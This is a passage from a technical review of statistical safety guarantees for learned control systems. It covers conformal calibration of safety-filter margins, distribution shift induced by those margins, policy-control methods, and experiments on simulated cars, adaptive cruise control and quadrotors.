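The rule still worked fairly well. When the filter chose again among all five critics at every step, the car failed in two of 50 runs, compared with one for critic 3 alone and about four for the average critic. The separate margins probably help because they keep critic 2's backup, the worst policy, out of most decisions. The filter prefers it to critic 3's only when critic 2's score is more than 1.5 higher.

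| Critics combined | Average critic | Best critic | New choice at every step | One backup per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 15% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| 1–3 | 11% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 1–4 | 9% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 1–5 | 8% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

These are violation rates over 50 runs. No ensemble had a lower rate than its best member, and the rate for the ensemble of critics 1 and 2 was about halfway between the better critic's rate and the average. An ensemble like this mainly protects against an unlucky training run. An engineer who can run 10,000 rollouts per critic could instead keep only the critic with the smallest margin, which was the safest one in this experiment.

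### Testing the finished filter

In the second stage, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai fix the filter, including its margin, and run it from new random starting states. Instead of using the critic's scores, they record the smallest distance to failure in each run and count the failures. Because the margin is already final, the car visits the states that this margin leads to.

The count gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of at most k failures in N independent runs is

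sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%. At any higher rate, so few failures would be even less likely.

The ensemble failed twice in 50 runs, an observed rate of 4%. If the true failure rate were 12.1%, the probability of two or fewer failures would be 5% (0.2% for zero, 1.1% for one and 3.7% for two). The runs therefore show only that the true rate is probably below about 12%.

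The second-stage theorem instead gives the probability of a safe run a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Its proof sets the conformal miss rate after counting the failures, although the standard theorem fixes that rate in advance. The bound still holds, because the lower 5% point of the Beta distribution is exactly the binomial bound, which needs no conformal argument.

Supporting a very low failure rate takes many runs. With no failures, the condition is (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05. For p = 0.1%,

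N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs, and two raise it to about 6,300. Lin and Bansal's batches of 75,683 are larger mainly because Lin and Bansal require near-certainty instead of 95% confidence.

The runs used to test a filter must also be separate from those used to choose it. If an engineer tests five filters and keeps the one with the fewest failures, that filter's result is partly luck. The engineer can either rerun the chosen filter from new starting states or hold each of the five to 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 failure-free runs per filter.

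### The price of rollouts

Simulating 3,000 highway runs of 200 steps each, or 600,000 steps in total, takes little compute. On a real robot, the same test at ten seconds per run would take more than eight hours of motion, plus the time to reset the robot after each run. Calibration is even harder outside a simulator, because it requires putting the car into thousands of chosen states and handing control to a backup policy that may fail.

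Finding rare failures takes many runs, even in simulation. If one starting state in 10,000 leads to a crash, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 runs from random starting states will include no crashes. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. In the highway simulator, the other two vehicles keep the same speed and lateral position, so the bound doesn't cover an oncoming driver who swerves, however many runs are used. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes and can miss the worst cases.

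Wang and colleagues calibrated critics for a simulated race car on a million two-second rollouts, allowing at most 1% of approved states to be unsafe, which gave margins of about 0.1. With one of these critics, the filtered car still crashed in 6 of 100 races. They attribute the crashes to large errors late in that critic's training. The calibration does not rule out this crash rate, because they drew the starting states uniformly, whereas in a race the controller determines which states the car visits.

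A filter can also run its rollouts while the robot is moving. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated racing drone. When the drone leaves the approved region, the filter simulates 158 runs from states around the nearest point on the region's edge. If any fail, it shrinks the sampled area and tries again until every run succeeds. The process took 47 milliseconds on average, and it replaces the single shift with a local one. But it requires a fast and accurate model of both drones, and Smith and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the states they sample, not for those the drone meets in flight.

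## Margins that change the data they were calibrated on

A new margin changes when the filter intervenes, and so which states the car visits. The critic's errors in those states may be larger than the ones the margin was meant to cover, even if the calibration used true value errors from rollouts. This shift may partly explain why the filter with the largest margin had the most violations on the highway.

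### How a valid margin loses its coverage

Suppose that, with a margin of zero, 92% of the states a car visits are on the open road and 8% are at the road's edge. The critic overestimates the value by 0.2 on the open road and by 1.0 at the edge. Split conformal prediction on 1,000 of these states, with a 90% coverage target, gives a margin of 0.2, which covers 92% of them. But with this margin the backup policy takes over earlier and swerves more often, so the share of visited states at the edge rises to 40% and the margin's coverage falls to 60%.

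Recalibrating may not help. The new data give a margin of 1.0. If the backup now takes over so early that the car rarely has to swerve, the edge's share might drop to 2%, and the next calibration would give 0.2 again. An engineer who recalibrated after every change would keep alternating between 0.2 and 1.0.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example that a valid margin can make a safe system fail. A quantity x must not fall below zero, but the controller's model has the effect of its commands backwards, so a command meant to raise x lowers it. The original controller happens to raise x, and every run is safe. With the plotted settings, the 90% bound on the model's error is 1.34. A filter with this margin issues a strong command to keep x away from zero, which drives x down instead. The model's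 error then exceeds 1.34 in every run, and every run becomes unsafe. Few real models have the sign of a command's effect wrong.

Other road users can add to the shift by reacting to the car. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous distribution shift" and looks for a margin at which the distribution stops shifting. In the two-state example, neither 0.2 nor 1.0 is such a margin.

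The most direct fix is to collect new data after the change. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on cruise control, requires fresh calibration or some other bound whenever the calibrated margin alters the filter. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* tests the finished highway filter on new runs. Such a test can reveal a bad margin only after the car has driven with it.

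### Reweighting the old data

If the engineer knows how often the car will visit each kind of state under the new filter, the old data may be enough. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives each calibration state s the weight

w(s) = (probability of s under the new filter) / (probability of s under the old filter)

For a new state s\*, calibration state sᵢ then counts for the share

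pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / ( w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ) + w(s\*) )

The new state also has a share. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest number for which the shares of all errors at or below it add up to at least 1 − α.

In the example, an open-road state has a weight of 0.60/0.92 = 0.65 and an edge state 0.40/0.08 = 5. The 80 edge states then make up about 40% of the total weight, so the margin rises to 1.0. Angelopoulos and colleagues plot a similar case with two groups, in which the unweighted quantile is much too low.

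The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that some states may become more or less common but the distribution of errors in any given state stays the same. This is reasonable for a fixed critic and backup policy on an empty road, because the backup achieves the same result from a given state regardless of which margin led the car there. It is less reasonable when other drivers react to the car's earlier behaviour in ways the recorded state leaves out.

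Weighting also makes the data less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss as a smaller effective sample size. A common rule of thumb for that size is (Σw)²/Σw², by which the 1,000 weighted states are about as informative as 420 unweighted ones.

Extreme weights can make the margin useless. If only one of the 1,000 old states had been at the edge, its weight would be 0.40/0.001 = 400. A new edge state would have the same weight, or 400/1,400 = 29% of the total. This share would be assigned to an infinite error, and because it exceeds 10%, the margin would be infinite. If the old data contained no edge states, no weighting could correct for their absence. However, one large weight need not ruin the result. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, bounds the coverage for a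 given calibration set using the variance of the weights and their average over the share α of new cases where they are largest, rather than the largest possible weight.

The weights are hard to obtain for a filter that nobody has run yet. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the weights are difficult to estimate in high dimensions and that estimation errors void the guarantee.

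### Lowering the promised coverage

Instead of correcting for the shift, an engineer can subtract it from the promised coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a general bound of this kind. For a fixed margin, it amounts to

new coverage ≥ old coverage − TV

where TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. In the two-state example, the probability of an error of 1.0 rises from 8% to 40%, so TV is 0.32. The bound is 92% − 32% = 60%, which is exactly the coverage that remains.

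For a shift of 0.05, the engineer could calibrate at 95% to guarantee 90% coverage. For a shift of 0.32, even a margin that covered every old state would guarantee only 68% coverage. The shift is the distance between the old and new distributions of the critic's errors, not of states, so moving to unfamiliar states does not weaken the guarantee if the critic's errors there are similar.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate this distance without knowing the two densities. The bound can also be far too loose. If the old errors are spread evenly over the values 0.00, 0.01, …, 0.99 and every error rises by 0.001, the old and new errors share no values. TV is then 1, and the bound gives no guarantee. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is only 0.01. *On a Probability Inequality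 for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to derive generally tighter coverage bounds.

### A calibrated limit on leaving the safe policy

Prinster and colleagues avoid estimating the shift by controlling its size. If a system draws its actions from known probabilities, it can compute exactly how much more likely a new policy makes each action. Conformal Policy Control starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is within a tolerance α, and an optimised policy π₁, which may be unsafe. It combines them as

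π_β(a | s) ∝ min{ π₁(a | s), β·π₀(a | s) }

The number β limits how far the combined policy can depart from the safe one. The combined policy is the same as the safe policy when β is small enough, and the same as the optimised policy when β is very large.

1. Run the safe policy and record the situations, actions and losses, where each loss lies between 0 and a maximum B.
2. Start with the smallest β in a grid and weight each recorded case by π_β(a | s)/π₀(a | s).
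3. Compute the weighted average loss, including one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst loss, B.
4. If the result is at most α, try the next larger β. Otherwise, stop and keep the last β that passed.
5. To act, draw an action from the safe policy and accept it with probability min{1, π₁/(β·π₀)}. If it fails, draw again.

In an invented example, a car in a single traffic situation can brake, slow down or keep going. In 200 recorded actions, the safe policy braked 140 times, slowed down 50 times and kept going 10 times. On four of those 10 occasions, the car came too close to an obstacle, which counts as a loss of 1. All other losses are 0, and the tolerance is 10%.

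| Limit β | Brake / slow down / keep going | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 70% / 25% / 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% / 62.5% / 12.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 20% / 60% / 20% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 17% / 50% / 33% | 16.1% |
| No limit | 5% / 15% / 80% | 37.0% |

The method selects β = 1, at which the car keeps going four times as often as under the safe policy but only a quarter as often as under the optimised one.

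The most aggressive policy that looks safe may be one whose risk the data understate. The upward search and the imaginary worst case guard against this, and the theorem adds an allowance for what remains:

average loss ≤ α + max{α, B − α}·ε

Here ε is the expected relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%.

The theorem requires that the safe policy is within the tolerance, that each policy gives some probability to every action another might take, that situations keep coming from the same distribution, and that the weights are exact. After several updates, exact weights would take too long to compute because they depend on every order in which the data could have arisen, so in practice Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as a single mixture.

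Policy control was tested on two main tasks. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, from three datasets on robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The method kept constraint violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraint. With control, the violation rate stayed close to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% may suit a search in which each failure wastes one test, but it would not be safe for controlling a car.

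Neither task involves driving, where a vehicle's next state depends on its last action. If each step of a run counted as a separate case, a new policy would change the distribution of situations and break an assumption of the theorem. Treating the whole run as one case avoids this, because the physics is the same under both policies and cancels out of the weight. The weight of a run is then the product of the action-probability ratios at each step. If the new policy makes each of 200 actions 1% more likely, the weight is 7.3; if it makes each 10% more likely, the weight is about 190 million.

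A further difficulty is that an ordinary safety filter chooses deterministically between the nominal and backup policies. Changing the margin can therefore raise an action's probability from zero to one, which makes the weight infinite. Conformal Policy Control would require the filter to switch at random with known probabilities.

### From average risk to high probability

Conformal Policy Control's guarantee, like split conformal coverage, is an average over possible calibration sets. A 10% risk guarantee would hold even if half the sets led to a risk of 0% and the other half to 20%, but an engineer has only one set. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) identify this limitation in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They add that the guarantee holds only for exact weights, and that no theory connects those weights to the mixture used in practice.

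Their replacement starts from a table of how likely each policy was to choose each recorded action. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and the last row gives approximate weights for the new policy. The method then simulates errors in the risk estimates and finds the largest underestimate among the candidate policies in each simulation. It adds the 1 − δ quantile of these underestimates to every candidate's estimated risk. If every candidate's risk then exceeds α, the safe policy remains in use.

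As the data grow, the probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds α falls to δ or below. This guarantee does not cover a fixed amount of data, which matters most when a robot has driven little.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast-cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model, with tolerances of 4% or 10% and δ of 10% or 20%. It had the lowest risk of the methods they compared and stayed within the tolerance with the intended probability. In a medical question-answering test with 1,000 random data splits, it also stayed within the tolerance reliably, but the selection rule from Conformal Policy Control did so less often than required. They leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning, which is closer to the car's problem, to future work.

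### A larger radius for each policy change

Action probabilities do not reveal how a pedestrian will react to a car. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle such reactions with a worst-case bound instead of weights. Their car plans a path that stays clear of every position within a radius r of the pedestrian's predicted path. After many runs of this plan, conformal prediction gives the radius q that would have been enough for those runs. The next radius, r′, must also allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan:

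r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

The factor κ is the product of two constants. The sensitivity constant S limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the car's commands, and L limits how much the commands change per unit change in the radius. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r
- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, the next radius is 1.1/1.3 = 0.85 metres. The radius can't shrink straight to 0.5 metres, because the pedestrian may behave differently when the car passes closer. If the first radius is already safe, the bound is correct and the planner finds a path, at least a fraction 1 − α of the next runs will be safe, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data.

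In the two-state example, raising the margin from 0 to 0.2 raised the 90% error from 0.2 to 1.0, so κ must be at least 4. With κ that large, the inequality has no solution, and an engineer who knew κ would not use a margin of 0.2.

κ is hard to find. In theory, S can be calculated from limits on how strongly each road user's next position depends on the current positions and commands. The engineer has to supply these limits, including those for the pedestrian, whose behaviour is the unknown part of the problem. The effects also compound over time. Suppose the gap between two possible positions can grow by 10% per step for both the car and the pedestrian. Suppose also that changing the car's command by 1 moves the car by 0.1 at the next step, and changing the car's position by 1 moves the pedestrian by 0.1. The formula then gives S = 2.5 for ten steps but about 13,500 for fifty, the length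 of their pedestrian test.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the constants by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change. This slightly lowers the confidence in the guarantee. It also requires data from small radii before anyone knows that they are safe, and such data is easier to collect in a simulator than on a street.

Their later paper applies the same update to safety filters, using the model's prediction error instead of the pedestrian's deviation. The table compares coverage in the pedestrian test and in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where κ was 0.3. The target coverage was 90%.

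| Rule | Pedestrian test | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | near zero | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate, with no allowance for the change | near zero at first, then recovers | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate and add the allowance | at the target | 99.8% |

All three rules kept every maze run safe, so the loss of coverage caused no collisions there. In a test with six drones, the allowance let the radius shrink from 8 metres to about 1 metre over five updates. Every run was again safe under all the rules, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. That test used a κ of 0.6, although the theory guarantees convergence only when κ is below 1/3.

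### Repairing a residual-based margin

An engineer could apply most of these methods to a critic's TD residuals. In a deterministic system, the residual for a given state and action does not depend on the filter, so correct weights would restore coverage of the next residual. Conformal Policy Control could count any residual above a fixed margin as a loss. The radius update would need a limit on how quickly the residuals can change with the margin, and that limit depends on both the car's dynamics and the critic. Adaptive conformal inference does not need this limit, but it corrects the margin only after misses.

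Even correctly weighted residuals are not value errors. At γ = 0.98, a constant overestimate leaves a residual of only 2% of its size while the danger is still ahead. In the two-state example, the residual is 0.004 on the open road and 0.02 at the edge. Correct weights raise the margin from 0.004 to 0.02, but the margin must be 1.0 to cover the overestimate at the edge. Weighting doesn't change the size of any recorded residual, so no finite margin from these data can exceed 0.02.

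Conformal Policy Control can use any bounded, observable outcome as its loss, so it does not have to use residuals. If the loss records whether a run came too close to an obstacle, the guarantee applies to that event, however wrong the critic is.

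## Cruise control with margins from observed prediction errors

A safety filter does not need a learned critic if the engineer has a physical model of the vehicle and can write safety as a formula. The margin can then come from the difference between the state the model predicted and the state sensors measure a moment later. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhiruo Zhou and colleagues built such a filter for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance. A controller proposes how hard to accelerate or brake, and the filter changes the proposal as little as safety requires.

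### From prediction error to margin

The car must stay at least 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel behind the lead car, and must not exceed 30 metres per second. With v for the car's speed, the safety function is

h = min{ gap − 3 − 1.5·v, 30 − v }

At 20 metres per second, the required distance is 33 metres, so a gap of 35 metres gives h = 2. Unlike a safety value, h describes only the present moment.

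Every tenth of a second, a fixed model predicts the next state, assuming that the car weighs 1,500 kg and the lead car keeps its speed. The nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and measured states, with speeds in metres per second, the gap in metres and the slope in degrees. If the model always overestimates the gap by 0.3 metres, the score is at least 0.3 at every step, whereas consistent errors cancel in a TD residual.

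Zhou and colleagues collected 500 such scores under normal conditions and allowed a miss rate of 10%. The split conformal formula then gives the 451st smallest score, 0.09188.

This number limits the error in the state, not the error in h. A gap 1 metre smaller than predicted lowers h by 1, and a speed 1 metre per second higher than predicted lowers it by 1.5. The worst combination for a state error of size e lowers h by

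√(1² + 1.5²) · e ≈ 1.803·e

The factor 1.803 is the Lipschitz constant of h, the most that h can change per unit change in the state. The margin therefore has to be 1.803 × 0.09188 = 0.1656. If the predicted h is at least that large and the state error is at most 0.09188, the next h cannot be negative.

The standard version of the filter nevertheless uses 0.09188 as the margin. A version that uses the full 0.1656 and includes the calibrated model among its checks kept 149 of 180 episodes safe, compared with 144 for the standard version. Even the full margin guarantees coverage only for a single step, with a probability of at least 90% minus the total-variation distance between the distributions of calibration errors and errors on the road. The guarantee also requires the final command to pass the check. When no command passes, the filter brakes as hard as it can, which may not be enough.

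### The comparison over 2,400 episodes

The main test combined twelve controllers, eleven of them learned, with four physical conditions: a normal car, a heavier car, a slope, and a heavier car with a weaker actuator on a slope. The lead car either braked once or drove in stop-and-go traffic. Each episode lasted up to 50 seconds and counted as safe if the car always kept the required distance and never collided.

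| Filter | Vehicle models checked | Requirement for the predicted next h | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,001 (41.7%) |
| Nominal | 1 | at least 80% of its present value | 1,785 (74.4%) |
| Static margin | 8 | at least 0.092 | 2,133 (88.9%) |
| Adaptive margin | up to 8 | at least 0.092, more after large errors | 2,262 (94.3%) |
| Fixed envelope | 8 | at least 0.45 | 2,287 (95.3%) |
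| Robust | 8 | at least 80% of its present value | 2,375 (99.0%) |

The cars collided in 904 episodes without a filter and in no episodes with a filter, so the filters differ only in how often they let the car follow too closely.

The adaptive filter beat the nominal one by 19.9 percentage points, but it also checked up to eight vehicle models instead of one. The eight models combine two masses, two slopes and two actuator strengths. To isolate the margin's effect, Zhou and colleagues used all eight models and ran another 2,400 episodes twice, once with a margin of 0.092 and once without. The margin raised the number of safe episodes from 1,993 to 2,102, a gain of 4.54 percentage points. It made 110 episodes safe and one unsafe.

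The robust filter had no margin from prediction errors and still did best. It checked the same eight models as the static filter, so its advantage probably comes from intervening earlier. When an 1,800 kg car is closing in on the lead car at 8 metres per second without braking, h falls by 0.8 metres per step. The robust filter intervenes when that drop is more than a fifth of h, which happens once h is below 4 metres. The static filter waits until h is below 0.89 metres, and the fixed envelope would wait until 1.25 metres. Full braking slows this car by only a third of a metre per second per step, so h would fall by about another 1.5 metres before recovering. Both would therefore brake too late.

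Planning further ahead does not ensure a safe distance if the model is wrong. A 20-step planner in the same study solved every one of its optimisation problems but kept the required distance in none of 200 runs, which the study attributes to model mismatch.

### Adaptive margins against a tuned constant

Every ten steps, the adaptive filter computes the 90% quantile of the last 100 errors and uses this value as the margin if it exceeds 0.092. The filter also stops checking vehicle models that predicted recent steps poorly. In a test on 180 episodes, adapting the margin alone raised the number of safe episodes from 144 to 161. Dropping models did not change the number of safe episodes, with or without the adaptive margin.

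However, the static margin of 0.092 is a weak baseline because nobody chose it for its results. Zhou and colleagues therefore used separate development episodes to pick the best of eight constant margins, then tested it on 180 new episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Tuned constant | 162 |
| Adaptive filter | 158 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 157 |
| Quantile of recent errors | 156 |
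| Robust filter | 171 |

The adaptive filter was 2.2 points behind the tuned constant, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points behind to 0.6 ahead. This result shows no sign that adaptation helps once the constant is well chosen. However, the development and test episodes covered the same kinds of conditions, which favours a constant. Adaptation might still help in unanticipated conditions. The experiments on ACoFi and on latent prediction errors did not compare adaptation with a tuned constant.

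Better coverage did not improve safety either. The last two adaptive methods listed before the robust filter in the table covered about 84% of steps, below the 90% target. Giving them a minimum margin of 0.092 raised coverage to between 90% and 91% but did not change the outcome of any of the 180 episodes.

The likely reason is that the additional covered steps had small errors. The large errors come from the lead car, because the model assumes that its speed stays constant. When the lead car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it loses 0.4 metres per second in one step. The resulting error of about 0.4 is far above 0.092, so the higher minimum does not help on steps where the lead car brakes hard.

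### From one step to a whole episode

In a further test, a margin of 0.092 covered 97% of separately collected steps with random cruising commands. Yet in all 120 full-length episodes, at least one error exceeded it. With 500 steps and a 3% miss rate, an average episode would have 15 misses. If the misses were independent, the chance of an episode without any would be

0.97⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000024

or about one in four million. If all the misses fell in 3% of the episodes instead, 97% of episodes would have none. One-step coverage is compatible with both. Here the lead car braked in every full-length episode, so every episode contained an error of about 0.4. Over the first ten seconds, 47.5% of episodes had no miss, probably because the lead car starts braking after eight seconds in stop-and-go traffic but only after ten in the other scenario.

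*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) covers a whole episode by dividing the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. This works even if the errors are correlated, because the probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step. For 90% coverage over 500 steps, the miss probability at each step can be at most 0.1/500 = 0.02%. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 4,999 calibration scores for a finite margin, ten times as many as the cruise-control study used. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) works out a similar case with 1,000 steps, two safety constraints and a 2% miss rate, which requires about 100,000 scores, but the study had only 2,000. More scores from random cruising would not solve the problem for the cruise-control filter,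 because the errors have to come from situations like those in the episode, including hard braking by the lead car.

The alternative is to treat each episode as one data point and score it by its largest error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) likewise considers a single bound for a whole run, because prediction errors at different steps can be correlated. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that a whole run stays safe if its largest error is within the calibrated radius and their controller can always satisfy its safety condition. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) covers a short planning horizon online, but it assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance can change, and sudden braking may violate that assumption.

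For the cruise-control filter, calibrating on the largest error in each episode gave values from 0.4005 to 0.4133. The fixed envelope of 0.45 exceeds all of these values and covered every error in all 120 test episodes, but only 92.5% of those episodes were safe. By the Lipschitz argument, the margin would have to be about 1.803 × 0.41 = 0.74. A larger margin also helps only while some command can satisfy it. In the test with the full one-step margin, the filter found no permissible command on 812 of 90,000 steps, and the car was too close on 439 of those.

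Improving the model had a much larger effect on the errors. When Zhou and colleagues went back over the 120 episodes with a model that allowed the lead car three possible accelerations (−4, 0 and 2 metres per second squared), the largest error dropped to 0.0035. A filter using this model could not determine which acceleration came next, so it would have to allow for the hardest braking at every step.

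### Adaptive shielding when the dynamics change

Cars and robots can also face changes that no sensor reports directly, such as a heavier load or less friction. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a model that adjusts to them. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of a few neural networks trained in advance:

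predicted state = b₁·g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ·gₖ(s, a)

The networks g stay fixed. The robot fits the weights b to its latest observed steps by least squares, so the model adapts without retraining.

When an obstacle is near, the shield draws several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It gives each action the score

predicted safety − 2·L·Γ

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety function and Γ is a bound on the prediction error from adaptive conformal inference, with a target of 2% misses. The factor 2 allows for errors in both the robot's position and the obstacle's. With a predicted clearance of 0.5, L = 1 and Γ = 0.1, the score is 0.3. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores or, if there are none, takes the action with the highest score.

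The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

δ + ε·(1 − δ)

where δ is the miss rate and ε is the average probability that no action passes. If δ is 2% and ε is 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the prediction error stays within Γ with a probability of at least 98% at every step, whereas adaptive conformal inference controls only the long-run average. The shield also applies no conformal margin in the first 100 steps of an episode, while it collects errors.

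Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on eight simulated tasks with random gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. They combined it with a change in training that discourages unsafe actions. With one standard learning algorithm and ten sampled actions, the combination lowered the share of unsafe steps on seven of the eight tasks. With another, it lowered the share on four and raised it on four. The largest drop was from 13.4% to 2.4%, but the change in training alone lowered the share on that task to 2.2%. Sampling more actions did not reliably help, which Kwon and colleagues attribute partly to prediction errors.

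The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps and made episodes take 5% to 45% longer. The combination balanced task performance and safety well in tests with more extreme physics and, on most tasks, additional hazards.

### Measured states, a usable model and a known safety function

The cruise-control filter read speeds, gap and slope directly from the simulator, so the tests included no sensor errors. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on a real 38-gram quadrotor flying around two obstacles in a strong artificial wind. A neural network learned the wind's effect, and conformal prediction on recent errors set the margin. The quadrotor was too close to an obstacle for 0.4% to 1.4% of the flight time, compared with 53% with earlier adaptive filters. With a robust filter that did not learn the wind's effect, it was too close for only 0.06%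 of the time but stayed farther away on average. All these filters relied on known obstacle positions, a basic flight model and a motion-capture system that measured the quadrotor's position 120 times a second.

How much a margin from prediction errors helps depends on the model. Kushwaha and Biron used such a margin with a learned linear model and had no violations when balancing a pole on a cart. On simulated running and walking robots, the prediction errors were large and the filter often could not meet its safety condition.

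A filter that steers from images may lack all three of these things. In *When World Models Lie*, a learned encoder's output is treated as the measured state and a learned critic replaces the safety function, so a bound on the latent prediction error limits only how much the critic's score can change.
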